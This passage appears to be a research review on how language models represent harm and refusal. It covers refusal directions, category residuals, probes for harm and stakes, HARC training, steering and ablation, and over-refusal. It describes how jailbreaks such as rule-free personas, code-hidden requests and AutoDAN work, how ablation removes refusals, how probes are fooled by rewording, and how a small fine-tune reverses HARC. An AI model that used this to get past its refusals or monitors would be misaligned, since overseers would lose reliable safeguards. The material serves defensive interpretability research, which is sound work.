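Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies across risk categories, while the refusal directions are more alike. Plausibly, several kinds of judgement lead to one common response. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe content in one area sometimes makes it unsafe in others, because the training may act on the shared refusal signal.

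In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied what is specific to each category of harm. They wrote matched pairs of prompts in 11 categories, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis indoors and the same plan for tomatoes. They computed a harm vector for each category and a general harm vector from pairs pooled across all categories. They then removed the general part from each category's vector, using the same subtraction as in ablation, to get a category residual. The residual has no component along the general direction, so if only general harm mattered, adding it to a harmless prompt should have no effect.

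Some residuals made models judge harmless requests as harmful. The residuals for hate and violence and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. The ranking of the 11 categories was almost the same across models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97, but it was less consistent for refusals, at 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate residual raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals on only 1.0 percent of prompts. The residual for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by just 5.1 points but caused refusals on 7.1 percent. A model can therefore judge a request harmful without becoming much more likely to refuse it, and the relation between the two depends on the kind of harm.

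A single harm reading is therefore a poor scale for comparing topics. If a hate request and a fraud request have the same reading along the general direction, the model may still represent one as worse through the category-specific part. Comparisons of degree are safer within one category. Measuring the general direction at a single layer is also incomplete, because most residuals raised the general harm reading at later layers even though they started at a right angle to that direction.

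Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. Harmfulness and refusal therefore always occur together in these pairs, which makes the two signals hard to tell apart. Including prompts the model mishandled, either harmful ones it answered or harmless ones it refused, had removed this problem. Taking the activations at the last token of the instruction should reduce it but may not eliminate it.

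### How the harm reading builds up over the layers

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, the cosine for harmful prompts rises from near zero in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to about 0.4 or higher in the late layers. Each layer has its own direction, which linear discriminant analysis chooses to best separate the two groups relative to the spread within each group. Directions estimated from independent halves or subsets of the data had cosines above 0.97 with one another, so estimation noise is unlikely to explain the rise. The same pattern appeared in Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models.

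The curves also differ by type of prompt. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the cosine passes a fixed threshold at about layer 7 and rises at 83 percent of the steps between layers. For social stereotypes, it passes the threshold at about layer 19 and rises at 58 percent of the steps. The paper interprets this as a difference in timing, but a weaker signal would also take longer to reach a fixed threshold. The delay could simply mean that the model represents stereotypes as less harmful, which would fit a graded signal.

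The gradual rise over layers doesn't support a graded representation. For that, the curves would have to separate by severity, and the training labels distinguish only harmful from safe.

The last part of the climb may also reflect refusal, because the measurement uses the last token of the input, which in a chat template is where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that a multilingual model separates harmful from harmless prompts most strongly at layer 9, in the middle of the network, where the group averages are still only 0.95 standard deviations apart. The change in activations that accompanies refusal grows from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, and its cosine with the harm direction never exceeds 0.10 in absolute value. Activations usually get longer with depth anyway, so the growth probably overstates how late refusal forms,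 but the near-zero cosines are unaffected because cosine doesn't depend on length.

Weng and colleagues traced the same sequence through the modules of 36 models, 18 before and 18 after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. To measure refusal, they decoded the residual stream into scores for the next word, as if the network ended there, and compared refusal words with compliance words:

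E(h) = log Σ exp(scores of refusal words) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance words)

The amount of refusal that a module writes is the change in E when the module adds its output. Attention modules carried more information about harmfulness, especially in early layers. MLPs wrote most of the extra refusal for harmful prompts, and they wrote it in late layers. The final quarter of layers supplied a median of 23 percent of the MLPs' positive contribution before post-training and 64 percent after it.

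Post-training did not make harmfulness systematically easier to read from the activations, but it strengthened the refusal signal that MLPs write in all 18 pairs. This is consistent with models learning to recognise harm from ordinary text and only later learning to refuse because of it. Decoding a middle layer as if it were the last favours late layers, but this can't account for all of the concentration there, because the same method found much less of it before post-training.

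In six reasoning models, harmfulness remained readable throughout the chain of thought, while the refusal signal written by MLPs stayed weak until it jumped just before the answer. This is compatible with the finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues that reasoning often settles the outcome, because E measures only refusal words. A chain of thought that reaches the conclusion that a request is illegal may have settled the outcome without making "I'm sorry" more likely as the next word.

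### What refusal reads in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of a model's judgement affects its refusal decision, using OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model whose developers also released its intermediate training checkpoints. The experiment compares the refusal direction with a second direction that separates activations just before the model approves of something from those just before it disapproves.

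The first step is to find a moral subspace, a small set of directions along which sentences with moral content differ from neutral ones. For example, one sentence describes a woman returning extra change that a cashier gave her by mistake, and its neutral counterpart describes her counting her change. The method also uses a set of request twins, which have similar wording but opposite moral standing, such as asking for help to embezzle an employer's funds and asking for help to manage them honestly.

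Reblitz-Richardson then copied activations from one twin's run into the other's and recorded how far the refusal and judgement readings moved. In the next runs, the copy included only the part of the activations within the first k directions of the moral subspace. The transfer is

R(k) = (shift when copying only k directions) / (shift when copying everything)

An earlier version of the test used a three-direction moral subspace. The full copy changed the refusal reading by −0.083 and the restricted copy changed it by −0.028, a transfer of 0.34. The main experiment enlarged the subspace step by step.

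| Moral directions copied (k) | Transfer to judgement | Transfer to refusal | min(0.25, judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

As the copied part grows, the effect on judgement keeps increasing, while the effect on refusal levels off near 0.25. The last column shows the fitted rule, in which refusal rises with judgement up to a ceiling. Copying the single harmfulness direction moved refusal by 0.33 of the full effect, about as much as copying the entire moral subspace did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow perception of harm and not on most of the moral content that the model uses to judge the same requests. About 76 percent of the effect on refusal comes from outside the 16 moral directions.

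The number of directions copied increases down the table, but the severity of the requests stays the same. The ceiling is therefore not evidence of a threshold like the one in the invented refusal rule. It could appear whether the refusal reading rose smoothly with harm or switched on at some level of harm.

The rule also rests on uncertain numbers. There were 42 twins, and the paper gives no confidence interval for the gaps between the two columns. For a related measure of the same contrast, the gap was 0.21, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 twins to settle whether that gap is real. The rule has one adjustable value and is fitted to four points, three of which lie on the plateau, so almost any curve that rises once and flattens would fit them. At layer 12, refusal transfer was 0.43 and judgement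 transfer was 0.53, a much smaller difference than at layer 16.

Another experiment on OLMo-3 suggests that judgement and refusal are not fully independent. The two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.10 at the token where the model commits to a reply, but removing the judgement direction raised refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100 harmful requests. Removing random directions had no effect.

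### Where the refusal direction comes from

The released checkpoints made it possible to trace both signals back through training. The moral subspace was essentially complete by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning then rotated it once, by about 40 degrees. For refusal, Reblitz-Richardson compared the final refusal direction with the direction that separates the same kinds of prompt in the base model. The cosine was 0.155, an angle of 81 degrees. Random directions with the same overall pattern of variation as the activations reached about 0.07, so the base model contains a weak precursor of the refusal direction. This precursor stabilized over 13 late pretraining checkpoints without moving any closer to the final refusal direction.

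Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts already give high readings along the chat model's refusal direction in base models. A small component shared by the harmfulness and refusal directions would be enough to produce this, since a direction can separate two groups of prompts without pointing straight from one to the other. Together with the results of Weng and colleagues, this makes it likely that models learn to recognize harm mostly in pretraining and acquire the refusal signal mostly in post-training. It would then be unsurprising if harm recognition were graded and the refusal signal were not, because a model learns about degrees of harm from a great deal of text, while post-training often teaches it either to answer or to decline.

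### A severity ladder, and three other models

Reblitz-Richardson also tested OLMo-3 on a severity ladder, which has five levels of similarly worded requests with increasingly bad intent. In the illustrative example, the requests concern making a monthly budget, avoiding a bank fee, keeping cash deposits below the reporting threshold, hiding income from the tax authority, and laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. The model refused 0, 17, 0, 17 and 17 percent of the requests at the five levels. Each level probably had very few requests, since the rates take only two values.

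OLMo-3 refuses more than half of the requests in a standard harmful set, so the flat result may mean that refusal depends more on openly harmful wording than on the intent behind a request. A bigger limitation for the question of degree is that the ladder records only refusals at each level, not a harm reading. The harm reading could rise at every step and stay below the point where the model refuses.

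OLMo-3 isn't typical of the four models. In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, the moral subspace transferred 0.85 of the refusal effect and 0.79 of the judgement effect, so refusal in that model draws on broad moral content. The harmfulness direction alone transferred 0.59. Removing refusal from Llama also lowered its moral judgement accuracy from 75 to 60 percent. Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, at 0.54 for refusal, but there were too few twins to tell whether that differs from judgement. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational and suggests that its refusal draws on harm.

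Llama and GPT-OSS also differ in how sharply they refuse. Reblitz-Richardson found a range of borderline requests that Llama refused between 40 and 70 percent of the time. In GPT-OSS, only 5.6 percent of the harmful requests fell in the middle band, and the paper describes its refusal as a step function. Reasoning inserted into GPT-OSS's chain of thought could still change its response. The model refused harmless requests in 7 of 7 cases when the inserted text described them as dangerous, and it complied with harmful requests in 6 of 10 cases when the text gave excuses for them.

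### Training the two signals to move together

Attackers can exploit a separation between recognising harm and refusing it. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plots successful jailbreaks by their harmfulness and refusal readings in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that assign the model a persona without rules kept the harmfulness reading high but lowered the refusal reading. Requests hidden in computer code lowered both. Prompts reworded by an attacking model lowered the harmfulness reading but raised the refusal reading. The model still complied with these, so a high refusal reading at one layer is evidently not always enough to cause a refusal.

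For the persona and rewording attacks, both readings were high again over the first 32 tokens of the reply, while the model was writing the harmful answer. The model represents the harm at that stage, but too late to prevent the answer.

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, fine-tunes a model so that both signals respond to harmful input. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

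L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosines of the activations with the two directions and m is a target value. Suppose that m is 0.3 and a persona attack has p_harm = 0.4 and p_ref = 0.1. The first term is zero and the second is 0.2, so training raises only the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any cosine above zero. The same penalties apply during the reply, and further terms teach explicit refusals and keep the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

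Chua and colleagues compared HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks, the rate for the code attack alone, refusals of safe prompts from XSTest, and the average score on five tests of general ability.

| Model | Version | All attacks | Code attack | Safe prompts refused | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
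| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average success rate of the attacks, but the models refused far more safe prompts and the code attack succeeded more often than before. HARC lowered the success rate of the attacks, including the code attack, and also reduced refusals of safe prompts. The fall in over-refusal is the most informative result, because it is what one would expect if some over-refusals come from a refusal signal that no longer matches the model's judgement of harm. On a second over-refusal test, the rate fell in Qwen but rose slightly in Llama, from 7.4 to 8.1 percent.

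The code attack remained the hardest to stop. HARC depends on the model already representing a prompt as harmful, but the code attack's prompts barely register along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction, so the training has almost no signal to strengthen.

The method may also change whether the signals are graded. The penalty pushes harmful prompts to m or above and harmless ones to zero or below, with no target in between. A model that started with intermediate harm readings for borderline requests could end up with only two levels. Chua and colleagues did not test requests of increasing severity, so it is unknown whether this happens. A penalty that favored refusal readings rising in proportion to harm might preserve the intermediate levels.

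HARC is also easy to reverse for anyone who can retrain the model. Fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples was enough to break it. Chua and colleagues attribute this to how narrowly HARC changes the model, which is also why the model's other abilities stay intact.

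## How far a harm or stakes signal carries across domains

Park and colleagues' residuals suggest that a model's signal for a category of harm has a general part and a part specific to that category. A monitor trained on weapons and fraud should also work on topics absent from its training data if the general part dominates, but it will miss them if the specific parts do.

### What two directions can have in common

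Suppose that a model has only two dimensions, that neutral prompts lie at (0, 0), and that difference in means gives these directions for two topics:

weapons = (0.87, 0.5)
fraud = (0.87, −0.5)

Both topic vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.87 × 0.87 − 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.5. Although the cosine is only moderate, both topics have the same reading, 0.87, along the common direction (1, 0). A monitor that used only this direction would catch both, but it would need the second coordinate to tell them apart.

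The common part here accounts for 75 percent of the squared length of the two vectors. For n directions of length 1 with the same cosine c between every pair, the share is

(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

so with 55 directions and a cosine of 0.5 it would be 51 percent. Each direction would then be about half general and half specific.

### Probes for 55 kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to racial hatred. They trained each probe on activations from every token of ten harmful prompts of its kind and ten harmless Alpaca prompts. The main experiments used the output of the attention modules, which gave better results than the residual stream. On held-out data from the same sources, the probes were 90 percent accurate on average.

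Shah and colleagues compared the 55 weight vectors by stacking them into a matrix and applying singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that accounts for the most of the vectors' total squared length, then the best direction at a right angle to it, and so on. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total. For a share of 95 percent, it was 1 at every layer except the second-to-last.

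Saying that the probes are low rank in this sense is a much stronger claim than saying that they have a part in common. If the vectors are equally long, the formula above gives 95 percent only when the cosine between them is about 0.95. The 55 probes therefore pointed in nearly the same direction. At a cosine of 0.5, reaching the same share would take 50 directions.

The probes' directions are suspiciously similar for subjects as different as tax planning and terrorism. This is likely because they share a baseline. All the probes contrast harmful questions with Alpaca prompts, so any difference between the two collections, including phrasing, becomes part of every probe's direction. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how models represent pain, shows how large this effect can be. The cosine similarity between two of its pain directions was 0.60 with the study's usual method and 0.92 when both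 used the same neutral baseline.

The small differences that remained between the probes had no visible connection to subject matter. Shah and colleagues clustered the weight vectors, and the clusters matched the 11 broad categories to which the 55 kinds belong no better than chance. But ten prompts per kind may be too few to detect the differences. Park and colleagues used 100 closely matched pairs for each of the same 11 categories and did find consistent differences.

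### Removing the shared direction and steering along it

Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87. The new probes again resembled one another, with a single direction accounting for at least 84 percent of their squared length at every layer.

The activations contain at least two directions that separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones almost equally well. The effective rank measures how similar the probes are to one another, not how many dimensions of the model carry information about harm. Shah and colleagues suggest that each kind of harm may have a nonlinear representation. More simply, the two sets of prompts may differ in several ways at once, such as vocabulary and sentence form, and a probe may need only one of these differences to separate them.

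They then steered the model along the dominant direction v, the one that accounts for most of the 55 vectors. The formula subtracts a dose of v and restores the activation's original length:

x' = |x| · (x − αv) / |x − αv|

On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a guard model rated 89 percent of the unsteered replies as safe. Steering raised that share to as much as 100 percent and slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Against AutoDAN, an attack that keeps rewriting a prompt until it works, steering cut the success rate from 94 to 50 percent. On Qwen2-7B, the attack succeeded every time with or without steering.

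Ablation had a much smaller effect. Removing either the dominant direction or all 55 directions raised the share of safe replies from 89 to 91 percent, a difference of two replies. MMLU accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.60 in one case and fell to 0.51 in the other, so changes of a few points on that test are probably not meaningful.

The reason steering worked is unclear, because singular value decomposition leaves the sign of v arbitrary. Subtracting v could therefore either raise or lower the harm reading. Raising it would probably cause refusals, as adding the harmfulness direction did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Lowering it might instead garble harmful replies as the model writes them, and a guard model would probably rate garbled replies as safe. MMLU is also a narrow measure of usefulness, since a model that had started to refuse harmless requests could still do well on multiple-choice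 questions.

### Weak transfer to HarmBench

Shah and colleagues tested their 55 probes on unfamiliar data, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 harmless maths word problems from GSM8K. They ran every probe on each prompt and took the highest score. Average accuracy was 0.65 with attention outputs and 0.60 with the residual stream. If the two sets count equally, labelling every prompt safe would score 0.50.

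The probes mostly erred by missing harmful requests. Accuracy on the maths problems was high at most layers, but accuracy on HarmBench was high only in the middle layers, and it was typically low at every layer when the probes used the residual stream. HarmBench accuracy was lower overall in Qwen2-7B. A high score from any one of the 55 probes was enough to flag a prompt, so all 55 had failed to detect each missed request.

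In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish Alpaca prompts from one of two sets of harmful prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was above 99 percent on new prompts from the same sources. On HarmBench, it was 29.0 percent after training on one harmful set and 7.5 percent after training on the other, so the probes must have classified most HarmBench requests as harmless. Unfamiliar topics are unlikely to be the main cause, since HarmBench covers many of the same harms. Wang, Wei and colleagues point to wording instead. One plausible explanation is that HarmBench requests are often commands, as Alpaca's are, while the harmful training prompts were mostly questions.

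To test the role of phrasing, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama probe that scored 99.3 percent on data including the original HarmBench requests classified only 21.0 percent of the altered versions as harmless. When the researchers also rephrased the altered prompts, it classified 98.0 percent as harmless. The probe had evidently learned how harmful requests are phrased. Trigger words also misled the probes, which flagged 40 to 80 percent of the safe prompts from XSTest as harmful.

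Maruyama and Pace give an even clearer example in *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, a forum report on seven kinds of harm over the training of OLMo 3 7B. Their directions separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts almost perfectly near the very start of training, when the model had learned practically nothing, because the tokens alone were enough to tell the two sets apart. Separation started near chance, as it should in a model with so little training, only when the test paired harmful prompts with harmless versions of the same structure.

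None of this rules out a general harm signal in the model. Latent Guard, the detector by Zhao and colleagues, still worked on many requests that attackers had rewritten persuasively. But the directions that Shah and colleagues found probably mix harm with phrasing, so the similarity between them is weak evidence that the model represents all 55 harms in nearly the same way. This mixing also makes the probes' scores unreliable as a measure of degree. One probe gave "threat" a score of 0.85 in a sentence about a severe threat of thunderstorms, and another gave "weapon" 0.92 in a sentence about kitchen knives.

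### High stakes without harm

Some requests, such as a patient's question about a drug dose, call for care even though they are neither harmful nor taboo. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) tests this broader kind of sensitivity in Llama-3.3-70B. The paper calls an interaction high-stakes if the text indicates that the model's output could have serious real-world consequences.

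The training data avoided some of the problems with the harm probes. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated pairs of high- and low-stakes situations involving the same kind of people and subject, then wrote messages for each in varied tones, lengths and languages. In one pair, both written in an anxious tone, a community asks how to gather evidence against a chemical plant illegally dumping waste, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project. McKenzie and colleagues also discarded messages dominated by words that gave away the stakes, such as "minor" or "trivial", leaving about 8,000 messages.

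GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues then dropped messages rated 4 to 7 as ambiguous and labelled the rest as low (1–3) or high (8–10) stakes. They filtered the test data in the same way. Because neither the training data nor the test data included intermediate ratings, the study cannot show whether the stakes signal is graded.

Restoring the middle of the scale would be an easy way to find out. When people rated samples from the test sets, their ratings differed from each other's by 1.7 points on average and from GPT-4o's by 1.6. That is probably precise enough to compare ratings with readings, although ambiguous cases had already been removed from the samples, and people might disagree more on those.

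The probes read the residual stream at layer 31 of 80. The type that did best in development uses two learned vectors, θ_v to score each token's activation and θ_q to decide how much the token counts:

score = Σ w_s (θ_v · a_s), with weights w_s = softmax(θ_q · a_s)

Here a_s is the activation at token s, and the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. In one example, the word "jammer" had a high stakes score, but "research" and "purposes" received most of the weight, so the probe classified the message as low-stakes. A simpler probe that averages the readings along one direction over all tokens did nearly as well.

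McKenzie and colleagues measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes message scores above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. The probe's AUROC was over 0.99 on synthetic test messages and averaged 0.916 on six outside datasets, which included medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues and attempts to elicit harmful replies. A classifier based on word statistics did far worse on these datasets, so the probe was not just counting alarming words. Such words still caused some errors. For example, the probe labelled a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes.

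The high-stakes probe's AUROC isn't comparable to the harm probes' accuracy, so the higher figure doesn't show that it transfers better. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy also depends on a threshold. If every score drops by the same amount on a new dataset, AUROC stays the same but accuracy can fall sharply. At a threshold that flagged only 1 percent of low-stakes messages, the high-stakes probe flagged 43 percent of high-stakes ones.

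Good transfer also doesn't prove that there is a single stakes signal. The training data covered dozens of subjects, including medicine, finance and cybersecurity, and a probe can add up several narrow signals. If a model represented medical stakes along (1, 0) and financial stakes along (0, 1), the two directions would be orthogonal, yet a probe along (0.71, 0.71) would read 0.71 for both. Ruling this out requires testing the probe on topics that were left out of its training data.

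The closest the study comes to such a test is its evaluation of the probe on domains missing from the training data, where results were weaker. On social media posts about mental health, the probe did worse than nearly all the language models that McKenzie and colleagues used as comparison classifiers. On conversations with tool-using agents, it missed many high-stakes cases, partly because the stakes depended on how a company had deployed the agent. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the target domain noticeably improved performance. This suggests that a probe trained on other domains captures much, but not all, of what makes a message high-stakes in a new one.

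### Category-specific signals in CAST

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, depends on the differences between categories. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, designed it to make a model refuse only chosen kinds of request. It adds a refusal vector v only if the activation h matches a condition vector c:

h' = h + f · αv, where f = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

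Here proj_c h is the part of h along c, and sim is cosine similarity, so f switches on when h is sufficiently aligned with c. At some layers the inequality is reversed. A rule can combine several conditions, each with its own vector and threshold, as in "refuse if the prompt is about hate speech or legal advice".

Lee and colleagues made condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health consultation and crime planning. They rewrote 1,200 everyday Alpaca prompts to fit each category and kept the originals as a sixth group. For each vector, they contrasted one category with the other five groups. With these vectors, they could add or remove refusals for one category, which shows that the activations distinguish these categories well enough to control refusal separately for each.

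This contrast removes most of what the categories share. In the two-dimensional example, the directions for weapons and fraud have a cosine of 0.5 when the baseline is a neutral prompt. If each topic is the baseline for the other, the same activations give differences proportional to (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. In CAST, four of the five comparison groups are special categories, so if all five categories had an equal sensitivity component, only a fifth of it would remain in each condition vector.

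The same method yields a general signal when the baseline is different. Lee and colleagues contrasted 4,050 harmful prompts from 45 categories with Alpaca prompts and used the result as a single condition vector. Three models of up to 8 billion parameters then refused between 83 and 91 percent of harmful test prompts and between 2 and 6 percent of harmless ones. The test prompts came from the same 45 categories, so these results don't show that the signal transfers to new kinds of harm.

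The results of Shah and of Lee are therefore compatible, because comparing categories with a common baseline shows what they share, while comparing them with one another shows how they differ. Park and colleagues provide the best evidence that harm representations have both a shared part and a category-specific part, because their matched pairs remove much of the difference in wording. They got similar results on a second set of 100 harmless prompts. However, they set the size of each added residual relative to the general harm vector, so their experiments show what a category-specific part can do at a given strength, but not how large it is in ordinary prompts.

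Maruyama and Pace found a similar mixture in OLMo. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug-related harm had closely aligned directions, while the direction for privacy violations remained far from them through to the final model. Some of this pattern was already visible before training, so wording probably explains part of it. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that deleting parameters important for one kind of harmful reply also reduced other kinds, although this concerns how models produce harmful text rather than how they recognise harmful requests.

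The category vectors in CAST may have little to do with sensitivity. Asking for a legal opinion is not dangerous, so a vector for it may only detect legal subject matter. Lee and colleagues also used CAST to make a model answer only one category of request and refuse everything else. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, and it generally worked better for categories whose meaning was further from the others, as one would expect if the vectors detect topics.

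CAST's switch is also a design choice, since the similarity it measures is continuous. Lee and colleagues note that moving the threshold θ makes the rule stricter or looser, but they did not explore this further. Loosening the threshold for hate speech would be a way to catch milder cases only if similarity rises with severity. If the vector mainly detects the topic, a history lesson about racist propaganda could score as high as a request to write some.

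## Eleven kinds of refusal and what they share

Chat models also decline many harmless requests. A text-only model can't transcribe a recording, and it can't proofread an essay the user forgot to paste. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares such refusals with refusals of harmful requests in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. The comparison helps separate sensitivity from refusal, because a signal that appears with both hate speech and a missing essay can't be a signal for sensitive topics.

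### Eleven sets of prompts in two clusters

The prompts come from four public collections, and the 11 sets fall into four groups.

| Group | Prompt sets | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and content policy | General safety | WildGuardMix |
| Safety and content policy | Safety concerns | CoCoNot |
| Safety and content policy | Hate speech; help with crimes; inappropriate topics; unqualified professional advice | SorryBench |
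| Capability limits | Unsupported requests, such as transcribing audio; humanizing requests, which treat the model as a person | CoCoNot |
| Underspecified requests | Incomplete requests; indeterminate requests | CoCoNot |
| Over-refusal | Unsafe prompts and safe ones with similar wording | XSTest |

For each set, Joad and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts the model should decline and 32 it should answer. They took the activations near the end of the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues had found refusal represented.

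In Gemma, the cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between the XSTest set and incomplete requests. Repeated draws of 32 prompts from one category gave cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences. A clustering algorithm put the safety sets and the XSTest set in one cluster and the other four sets in a second. The average cosine was 0.71 within the first cluster, 0.64 within the second, and 0.42 between the two.

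Part of the similarity between the clusters probably comes from the choice of harmless prompts, as with Shah and colleagues' 55 harm probes. For nine of the sets, the prompts that should be refused came from CoCoNot or SorryBench and the harmless ones from WildGuardMix, so those directions also reflect the difference in style between two collections. Only the general safety set and the XSTest set take both kinds of prompt from a single collection. Their directions have an average cosine of 0.18 with the four non-safety directions, compared with 0.51 for the other five directions in the safety cluster.

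The XSTest direction doesn't really represent over-refusal, since it contrasts unsafe prompts with safe ones. Joad and colleagues separately compared refused and answered prompts, first among harmful requests and then among harmless ones, which produced two directions. If one signal caused both kinds of refusal, these directions should be nearly parallel. Their cosine was 0.28, although repeated estimates of each direction agreed at 0.77 or better. So over-refusal may involve a partly different signal, if the labels record Gemma's own refusals and not another model's.

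Differences in subject matter probably don't explain the clusters, because every set covers many subjects and all 11 include politics and law. The researchers also had a language model rewrite prompts to invite a different kind of refusal while keeping the same subject. When they rewrote safety prompts as capability requests and steered along the new direction, the number of refusals that cited the model's limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites changed the number of refusals of the intended kind by between −3 and +7. The directions seem to carry some information about the reason for a refusal, but most of the evidence comes from one of the six rewrites.

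*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found differences between kinds of refusal. It used 213 matched groups of prompts, each containing a question beyond the model's knowledge, an unsafe request, and a control for each of the two. In all six models and at every layer, the activations for the two refused prompts were less alike than those for the two controls. The refused prompts could still share a refusal component, because this measure compares whole activations.

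### Steering and ablation seem to disagree

Joad and colleagues steered each model along all 11 directions and counted refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the highest dose, every direction made Gemma refuse roughly 90 percent or more of both sets. That leaves little room to see how the directions differ, so the lower doses are more informative. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused.

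| Direction | Dose 10 | Dose 30 | Dose 60 | Dose 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified advice | 29% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Hate speech | 22% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| General safety | 25% | 59% | 99% | 100% |
| Indeterminate requests | 22% | 40% | 71% | 90% |
| Humanizing requests | 24% | 38% | 66% | 97% |
| Incomplete requests | 20% | 38% | 47% | 88% |

The curves all rise, but the non-safety directions need a larger dose. Refusal rates on harmful prompts were already between 89 and 97 percent at dose 10, so they had little room to differ.

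The refusal rate without steering is less clear. Joad and colleagues give it as 50 percent for both harmful and harmless prompts, because they chose equal numbers of prompts that the model had previously refused and answered. But at dose 10, Gemma refused 20 to 29 percent of the harmless prompts. Its true rate for these prompts without steering was probably well below 50 percent, since steering towards refusal is unlikely to have halved over-refusal. A new measurement of Llama without steering found refusal rates of 44 percent for harmful prompts and 26 percent for harmless ones.

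The researchers then ablated one direction derived from safety prompts. Before the ablation, Gemma refused all the test prompts that called for refusal. Afterward, it refused 0 to 15 percent of those in the safety cluster, but 34 to 45 percent of those in the four non-safety sets. Llama and Qwen also refused about 30 to 50 percent of the prompts in most of the non-safety sets, but Llama refused only 11 percent of incomplete requests and Qwen 15 percent.

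Steering results seem to point to one refusal mechanism, and ablation results to several. Simple geometry explains part of this difference. Suppose a single direction r controls refusal and a category direction v has a cosine of 0.5 with it. Adding 6v to an activation raises its component along r by 3, so steering harder makes up for the imperfect alignment. But if a refused prompt's activation is 3r, its component along v is 1.5, and ablating v lowers its component along r by only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, from 3 to 2.25. The model may well still refuse. So a direction can be accurate enough for steering but far too inaccurate for ablation, even if there is only one refusal signal.

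This can't be the whole explanation, because ablating a category's own direction should remove most of what sets its prompts apart. Joad and colleagues ablated each of the 11 directions in Gemma on 227 prompts that it normally refuses, drawn from all the sets. For ten of the directions, ablation stopped at most 4 percent of the refusals, and for the one for help with crimes, it stopped 14 percent. Ablating the direction for incomplete requests stopped none, not even refusals of incomplete requests. Gemma's refusals evidently don't depend on any one of these directions.

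Joad and colleagues also report that a direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets stopped 70 to 87 percent of refusals, depending on the model, and take this as evidence of a shared component. Their detailed results make that evidence less convincing. The figures for Gemma and Llama match the best of five directions built from short questions that the model had refused crisply, and the figure for Qwen matches a direction built from WildGuardMix alone. Directions built from an even mix of the sets, without such filtering, stopped 27 to 46 percent of refusals on average, depending on the model and the number of prompts. In Gemma, one direction built from WildGuardMix stopped 76 percent of refusals, while the general safety direction, built from the same collection, stopped 2 percent. The choice of prompts apparently matters a great deal for ablation, even within one collection.

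### A shared core of latents

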